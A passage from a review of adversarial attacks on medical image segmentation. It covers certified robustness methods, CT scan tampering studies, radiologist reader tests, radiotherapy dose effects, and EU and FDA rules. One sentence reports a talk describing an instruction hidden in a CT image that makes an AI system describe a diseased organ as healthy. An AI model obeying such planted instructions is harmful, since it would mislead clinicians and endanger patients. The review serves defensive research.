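A denoiser can reduce certified accuracy when the noise is low. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023), by the same research group, tested one on street scenes from Cityscapes. With one network trained on noisy photographs, the denoiser lowered certified accuracy from 88% to 70% at σ = 0.25, but raised it from 34% to 55% at σ = 0.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the denoiser because that network had already been trained to handle noise.

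### The pixels that certified Dice leaves out

The certified Dice score in the medical study ignores pixels on which the software abstained, and this can make a mask look much better than the guarantee allows. Suppose a tumour has 1,000 voxels. The software certifies 800 of them as tumour and 50 as healthy tissue, and abstains on 150. Outside the tumour, it certifies 20 voxels as tumour by mistake and abstains on another 150. Without the abstentions, the Dice score is

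2 × 800 / (820 + 850) = 0.96.

An attacker might turn all the doubtful voxels inside the tumour into healthy tissue and all those outside it into tumour. The guaranteed score is therefore only

2 × 800 / (970 + 1,000) = 0.81.

The omission may also explain why, in the medical results, the noise-trained network had a higher certified Dice score for the lungs (0.96) than its ordinary score on unaltered images (0.91). Leaving out the doubtful pixels makes a high certified score easier to achieve. The network may also do better on noisy images than on clean ones because it was trained on noise.

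### Boundaries, small lesions and coarser labels

Abstentions are most common where labels meet, because a little noise moves the predicted boundary back and forth. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* that SegCertify abstained on 19% of boundary pixels and 5% of other pixels in Cityscapes. Laousy and colleagues saw the uncertain zone around the clavicles widen as they added noise.

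Most of a small lesion lies close to its boundary. In a ball with a radius of 3 voxels, about 70% of the volume is within one voxel of the surface, compared with 7% in a ball with a radius of 40. Noise can also hide a small, faint liver tumour entirely, as it can in diffusion purification. A noise level of σ = 0.25 is higher than DiffPure mostly used on CIFAR-10. If the network finds no tumour in most of the noisy copies, the tumour may be certified as healthy liver.

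Anani's group noticed that unstable pixels often waver between related labels, such as car and truck. Their method, AdaptiveCertify, then certifies a coarser label, such as vehicle, instead of abstaining. It arranges the labels in a tree and works as follows:

1. Segment a few noisy copies and average the probabilities for each pixel.
2. If the two most likely labels are close, assign the pixel to a coarser level of the tree. The closer they are, the coarser the level.
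3. Segment 100 fresh copies, translate each pixel's labels to its assigned level, and count.
4. Test the counts as in SegCertify, with the same radius.

AdaptiveCertify must choose the level using separate copies, as SegCertify does for its guess, or the statistical test would be invalid. On Cityscapes, it lowered the abstention rate from 7.3% to 5.2% overall and from 19.3% to 13.7% at boundaries. On COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday photographs with 171 labels, it lowered the rate from 21.7% to 14.2%.

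A coarse label carries less information, and a certifier could win by calling everything "object". Anani and colleagues therefore give each correct certified pixel a score of

(log K − log G) / log K,

where K is the number of labels in the full set and G the number that the certified label covers. A label from the full set scores 1.

The AdaptiveCertify paper did not test medical images, but organs and their tumours form a natural hierarchy of labels. Suppose the network labels a voxel as liver tumour in 55 of 100 noisy copies, healthy liver in 44 and background in one. SegCertify would abstain. AdaptiveCertify could certify "liver, with or without tumour", because 99 copies agree on that. If there are four labels in all (background, spleen, healthy liver and liver tumour), this certificate scores 0.5.

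Such a result would help a surgeon who needs the volume of the whole liver, since the organ's mask would have no hole where the tumour is, but it would not help an oncologist measuring the tumour. At the liver's outer edge, where the network's prediction varies between organ and background, the only label that covers both gives no information. The method also does not help with masks that have only two labels, such as those for every skin and polyp image in Laousy's study.

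### From pixels to volumes and distances

Clinicians use volumes and distances, and a set of pixel certificates can bound both. In the tumour example, the software certified 820 voxels as tumour and abstained on 300. If it certified all the others as healthy, the tumour's volume in the smoothed mask must lie between 820 and 1,120 voxels after any attack within the radius. The Holm correction justifies this bound by ensuring that all the certificates in an image hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence.

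A low abstention rate is enough for a useful limit on tumour volume, but not on boundary distance. The boundary must lie in the band between the certified tumour and the certified healthy tissue, so a thin band usefully limits how far the outline can move. But a few uncertain voxels on the far side of the liver allow for a false tumour there, and the largest possible boundary error is then the distance to those voxels. HD95 excludes such errors only if they affect no more than 5% of the boundary points.

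These bounds are pessimistic because they assume the attacker can flip every uncertain voxel at once. The attacker has only one perturbation, and a change that enlarges the tumour on one side may not shrink it on the other. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) takes this into account by adding different amounts of noise to different regions of the image and then solving one optimisation problem for all the pixels together. This gives a tighter bound on the number of labels an attacker can change, but it requires a lot of computation. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, cite 153,600 noisy copies and 20 minutes for each street scene.

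Massena's group avoids sampling altogether. They build a network whose layers cannot amplify a change, so its Lipschitz constant L is known to be at most 1. If a pixel's highest score leads the next one by a margin M, no perturbation shorter than

R = M / (√2 · L)

can change its label. The pixels also have to share the attacker's budget. Changing the labels of several pixels takes a perturbation of length at least √(R₁² + R₂² + …), so the software sorts the pixels by R and counts how many of the weakest fit into the budget. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, for example, a perturbation of length 0.1 could change at most 100 of them.

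This gives a direct limit on the share of a polyp that an attacker can make the network miss. On Kvasir-SEG, a set of colonoscopy images, the limit averaged 61% of the polyp for perturbations with an l2 length of 0.1, 77% at 0.2 and 87% at 0.3. Even at 0.1, which is smaller than any perturbation in the table of radii, the network is guaranteed to find only 39% of the average polyp. The network may miss some of the polyp even without an attack, but the main text gives no figure for unaltered images. Real attacks may also achieve less than the limit allows. In tests on photographs of pets, the gap between the guaranteed accuracy and the accuracy under actual attacks grew with the size of the perturbation.

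The method is much faster than SegCertify, taking about 0.1 seconds per image on Cityscapes compared with about 60. At a length of 0.1, it certified 82% of pixels as correct and SegCertify certified 83%. At 0.17, the gap widened, with 77% for the method and 85% for SegCertify. The method's guarantee is also certain, whereas SegCertify's depends on sampling. But the developer has to train a special network, and designs such as UNETR are ruled out because standard transformer layers have no fixed Lipschitz constant.

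### Volumetric scans and work since 2025

In 2023, Laousy and colleagues left 3D scans to future work, and certificates for CT or MRI volumes remain hard to find. *CalCErt* (2026), which certifies how well a medical classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, still cites their study as its example of certified medical segmentation.

One obstacle is the amount of computation. If software processes a region of 512 × 512 × 96 voxels in 100 overlapping cubes, the 110 noisy copies that SegCertify needs require 11,000 passes through the network. A denoiser adds 11,000 passes through a 3D diffusion model. With 25 million voxels to test, the Holm correction also becomes stricter, and at first 99 of the 100 copies used for testing have to give the same label. Using 1,000 copies would lower the requirement to roughly 84% but multiply the computation by nine. A hospital could run this overnight for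 a few difficult cases, but hardly for every scan.

Lipschitz networks seem more practical for 3D because they would need only one pass per cube. Exact verification, which computes every output a network could produce for a set of inputs, is much further from practical use in 3D. Massena and colleagues note that the segmentation tasks in the leading verification competition use networks with fewer than a million parameters.

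A different kind of guarantee is weaker but scales more easily. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) draw 8,000 random perturbations from a chosen set, run the network on each, and compute a range for each label's output at every pixel. If one label's range lies entirely above the others, they count the pixel's label as fixed. This took 5.6 minutes for a U-Net that outlines lungs on chest X-rays and 9.8 minutes for one that segments retinal blood vessels.

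With 99.7% confidence, the ranges hold for at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn at random from the same set. An attacker, however, can search for the remaining 0.1%. In Malik's study, random noise barely affected the networks but PGD ruined their masks, so a network could pass this kind of test and still fail completely under attack. The method suits random disturbances, such as detector noise, better than deliberate ones.

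## Evidence from hospitals, readers and regulators

Attack studies usually assume that someone can alter a scan before it reaches the segmentation network. They also leave open whether a clinician would notice the faulty mask and whether the error would change the patient's treatment. Evidence from hospitals is strongest on access to scans and weakest on whether segmentation errors change treatment.

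### Altered scans in a working hospital

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested whether an intruder could intercept and change CT scans on their way from the scanner to the hospital's image archive. They scanned a medical dummy and succeeded in changing the images, largely because the scans crossed the internal network unencrypted. The supplier of the archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them its other customers did not encrypt this traffic either. Practice may have improved since 2019.

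In a separate experiment, the group used a generative network to insert lung tumours into real patients' scans or remove them. Three radiologists each read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with inserted tumours, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with the tumours removed. On the 20 unaltered scans, they made one mistake in 60 readings. (The paper's text puts the success rate for removals at 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, but its counts per patient give 90%.)

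The radiologists then read 20 more scans, knowing about the attack, but the warning helped only a little. Inserted tumours still deceived them in 60% of cases according to the paper's introduction, or 70% according to its results section. For removed tumours, the figures are 87% and 90%. The radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected a removal at 5 of 23 unaltered places. Tampering is presumably rare, so readers this suspicious would raise many more false alarms than true ones.

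The CT-GAN study supports the assumption that an attacker can reach the scans. However, CT-GAN inserted or removed tumours visible to a reader and did not compute a perturbation against a segmentation network, so the study provides no evidence on how well PGD, VAFA or any other attack on segmentation would work in a hospital.

The main remedy proposed by Mirsky and colleagues, having the scanner digitally sign each image, also applies to adversarial perturbations. Any later change invalidates the signature, whether it is a false tumour or a perturbation of 8/255. The standard file format for medical images can already store signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen an archive use them. Signing does not reduce accuracy on unaltered scans, whereas most defences built into networks do. However, the viewing software has to check the signature, and signing cannot protect against malware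 that alters the image before the scanner signs it.

### Would a clinician notice?

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, ran a similar test on mammograms. They used generative networks to insert or remove cancerous tissue, and the altered images fooled a diagnostic network in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists then tried to tell the real images from the fakes, and identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. After training on 100 pairs of real and altered images, two of the five were significantly worse at recognising real images, and the other three showed no significant change.

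These images also had visible changes. Zhou and colleagues think that adversarial noise may be easier for an expert to catch, because the network's wrong answer no longer matches what the image shows. In segmentation, where the clinician sees the outline drawn over the scan, this argument is convincing for fragmented masks. It is less convincing for the plausible masks that targeted attacks produce and for tumours whose true edge is faint.

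Checking also takes time. An abdominal scan can have several hundred slices, and a clinician who examined the outline on every one would lose much of the time the network was meant to save.

Neither reader study gave radiologists a perturbed scan or asked them to correct a corrupted outline. The perturbation studies described earlier mostly relied on similarity scores or the researchers' own judgement of visibility. More broadly, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation rather than with radiologists in their normal workflow. A useful experiment would give clinicians a mix of ordinary outlines and outlines corrupted by attacks, under their usual time limits, and measure the Dice score and volume error after they made corrections.

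### Recorded attacks

A limited search of research papers and trade press found no confirmed report of an adversarial attack on a clinical segmentation system. The 2019 review *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* described adversarial attacks as "somewhat theoretical at present". More recent warnings concern other methods. In *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, a report on security talks at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, Behrends describes a phishing email that left a county's health service working on paper for months, and an instruction hidden in a CT image to make an AI system describe a diseased organ as healthy.

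The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A successful perturbation is hard to see, and its effect looks like an ordinary segmentation error, which a clinician would correct without reporting. To recognise an attack, the hospital would need an untouched copy of the scan or some other reason to suspect tampering. The search also did not cover incident databases, which may contain cases that no journal or newspaper published. Still, nothing in the public record suggests that such attacks are common.

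### From Dice points to volume and dose

Even a large fall in Dice score does not reveal how much harm a patient would suffer. Suppose a tumour fills 1,000 voxels. All three of these masks score 0.80:

| Predicted mask | Voxels in mask | Correct voxels | Volume error | Tumour missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to one side | 1,000 | 800 | None | 20% |
| Too small | 667 | 667 | −33% | 33% |
| Too large | 1,500 | 1,000 | +50% | None |

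The shifted mask would correctly show a doctor whether the tumour has grown, but in radiotherapy it could leave a fifth of the tumour outside the target. The oversized mask would cover the whole tumour but also direct radiation at healthy tissue half the tumour's volume. The undersized mask could make a stable tumour seem to have shrunk by a third since the last scan.

In radiotherapy, the effect also depends on where the error lies. The dose is high in the tumour and falls steeply at its edge. If it falls by 3 Gy (gray, the unit of radiation dose) per millimetre beside an organ, an outline that is wrong by 3 mm could misstate the organ's maximum dose by 9 Gy. Where the dose changes by only 0.1 Gy per millimetre, the same outline error changes the maximum by 0.3 Gy. The effect also depends on whether the dose limit applies to the organ's average or its maximum. A few false voxels barely change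 the average over a large organ, but even one in the wrong place can determine the maximum.

Studies of ordinary segmentation errors have found some differences that were harmless and others that mattered. *Nested-block self-attention for robust radiotherapy planning segmentation* (2021) compared a network's outlines of head and neck organs with manual ones. The doses differed by less than 2 Gy for every organ analysed, and the differences were tolerable even in two cases where the organs lay right beside the high-dose region.

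*A Modality-Adaptive Method for Segmenting Brain Tumors and Organs-at-Risk* (2018) found a more worrying difference at the optic chiasm, the small structure where the optic nerves cross. Planners generally limit its dose to 54 Gy. The maximum dose calculated from the network's outline was somewhat above that limit. The treatment plan was based on manual outlines, so the network's error changed only the reported dose. If the planning software had used the network's outline to shape the beams, the error could have changed the dose the patient received.

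*One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent* (2026) examined scans taken during a course of treatment. Redrawing the organ outlines, instead of reusing those from the planning scan, changed the dose assessment in some cases. The result can also depend on the measure used. *Divergent Clinical Equivalence Findings from DVH and NTCP Metrics* (2024) compared alternative organ outlines by the dose that parts of the organ receive and by the estimated probability of complications, and the two measures gave different results on whether the outlines were clinically equivalent.

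None of these results comes from an attack, and no published study seems to have measured how an attack changes tumour volume or radiotherapy dose. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) comes closest. It tested attacks on brain tumour segmentation in 283 datasets. The strongest, an iterative form of FGSM, reduced the Dice score by 48% for the whole tumour and by 66% for the enhancing part, which takes up contrast agent. But the paper reports only Dice scores, which do not show whether the masks grew, shrank or moved.

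Ordinary segmentation errors change the dose only slightly, but this probably does not hold for attacks. Ordinary errors tend to lie near the organ's true edge, while PGD often scatters false regions far from it. A dose study would need to recalculate treatment plans from existing attacked masks and then compute the dose that the resulting beams would deliver to the correct anatomy.

### Is the threat realistic?

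Even if the attacks work, a sceptic can doubt that anyone would use them. Someone who can alter scans in a hospital network can also delete them, swap two patients' images or change the finished outline, none of which requires knowledge of the segmentation network. An attacker who wants to deceive the doctor as well as the software has more reason to insert a visible tumour, as Mirsky's group did, than to add noise that affects only the mask.

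*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) argues the opposite, that bounded noise is a more feasible attack than generating false anatomy and therefore a more likely one. Synthetic changes are hard to control and may look unrealistic, and the networks that produce them can need large training sets, whereas noise kept within a small limit leaves the image looking real. CT-GAN's false tumours convinced radiologists nearly every time, which weakens the point about realism. The paper also cites a forecast that 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems through 2022 would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples, but that figure doesn't separate out adversarial examples.

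The two positions partly concern different workflows. Visible tampering is the greater danger when a radiologist reads the scan and the mask is a minor aid. If software passes the mask straight to a volume measurement or dose calculation, a perturbation that spoils only the mask becomes more useful to an attacker, because nobody may compare the mask with the image. A hospital can judge which case applies by checking who looks at each mask before anyone acts on it.

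Running attacks is also useful when no attacker is expected, because a worst-case test can show what a network has failed to learn. Ordinary validation measures average performance on scans much like those used in training. The heart-symbol attack by Bortsova's group, for example, exposed a weakness that scores on ordinary X-rays had not revealed. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly calls for clinical models that can cope with corrupted inputs, malicious use, missing data and changes in how images are acquired.

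No one has yet tested this second argument directly, and robustness to attacks may not carry over to everyday use. A study could rank several networks by their scores under a strong attack, then rank them again by how often clinicians had to correct their outlines. If the two rankings matched, attack tests would be useful even to hospitals that don't expect attacks.

In *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) treat the threat as serious enough to plan for. Their review covers segmentation, diagnosis, image reconstruction and report writing, and lists patient harm, disrupted operations and loss of trust as potential consequences of attacks. They recommend robust training, safeguards throughout a system's life and cooperation between disciplines. This approach is sensible given the uncertainty about attackers, because signatures, access controls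 and checks on outlines also protect against simpler tampering and ordinary mistakes.

### European law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act mentions adversarial examples. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A separate paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults that arise without an attacker. The version cited here, published by the European Commission, predates the amendments of July 2026.

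The article requires developers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use and the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no minimum score under attack and specifies no attack or perturbation budget. Measurement methods matter a great deal for segmentation because a developer who tested only with a weak attack could still report excellent robustness. Nolte and colleagues (2024) identify shortcomings in the provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and hope their analysis will inform the missing standards.

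The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's compliance date for high-risk systems in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards arrived late. A segmentation product falls under the high-risk rules if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it.

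Two other provisions may reduce the effect of Article 15 on such products:

- The Commission may limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, where device law already gives equivalent or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, and the overall level of protection must not fall.
- A type of system already lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, provided its design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore still buy an older segmentation product after August 2028 that nobody had tested under Article 15.

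The roles of the two sets of rules may change again. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

### Guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the subject through its guidance on medical devices. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in final form in February, covers security in device design and labelling, and the evidence manufacturers should include when they apply to sell a device. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the FDA asks manufacturers to build security into their quality systems and to use a development process that reduces vulnerabilities throughout the product's life. The recommendations are not binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026).

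The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It plans to publish a final version but has put it on its "B-list", the lower of two priority levels for planned documents.

FDA reviewers may already ask for more than the final guidance on AI suggests. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in AI-specific security questions, such as those on data poisoning, since the draft appeared. Some of these questions concerned products that never connect to the internet and have only one USB port. This account is a law firm's impression of its clients' applications, and its examples do not include attacks on segmentation masks.
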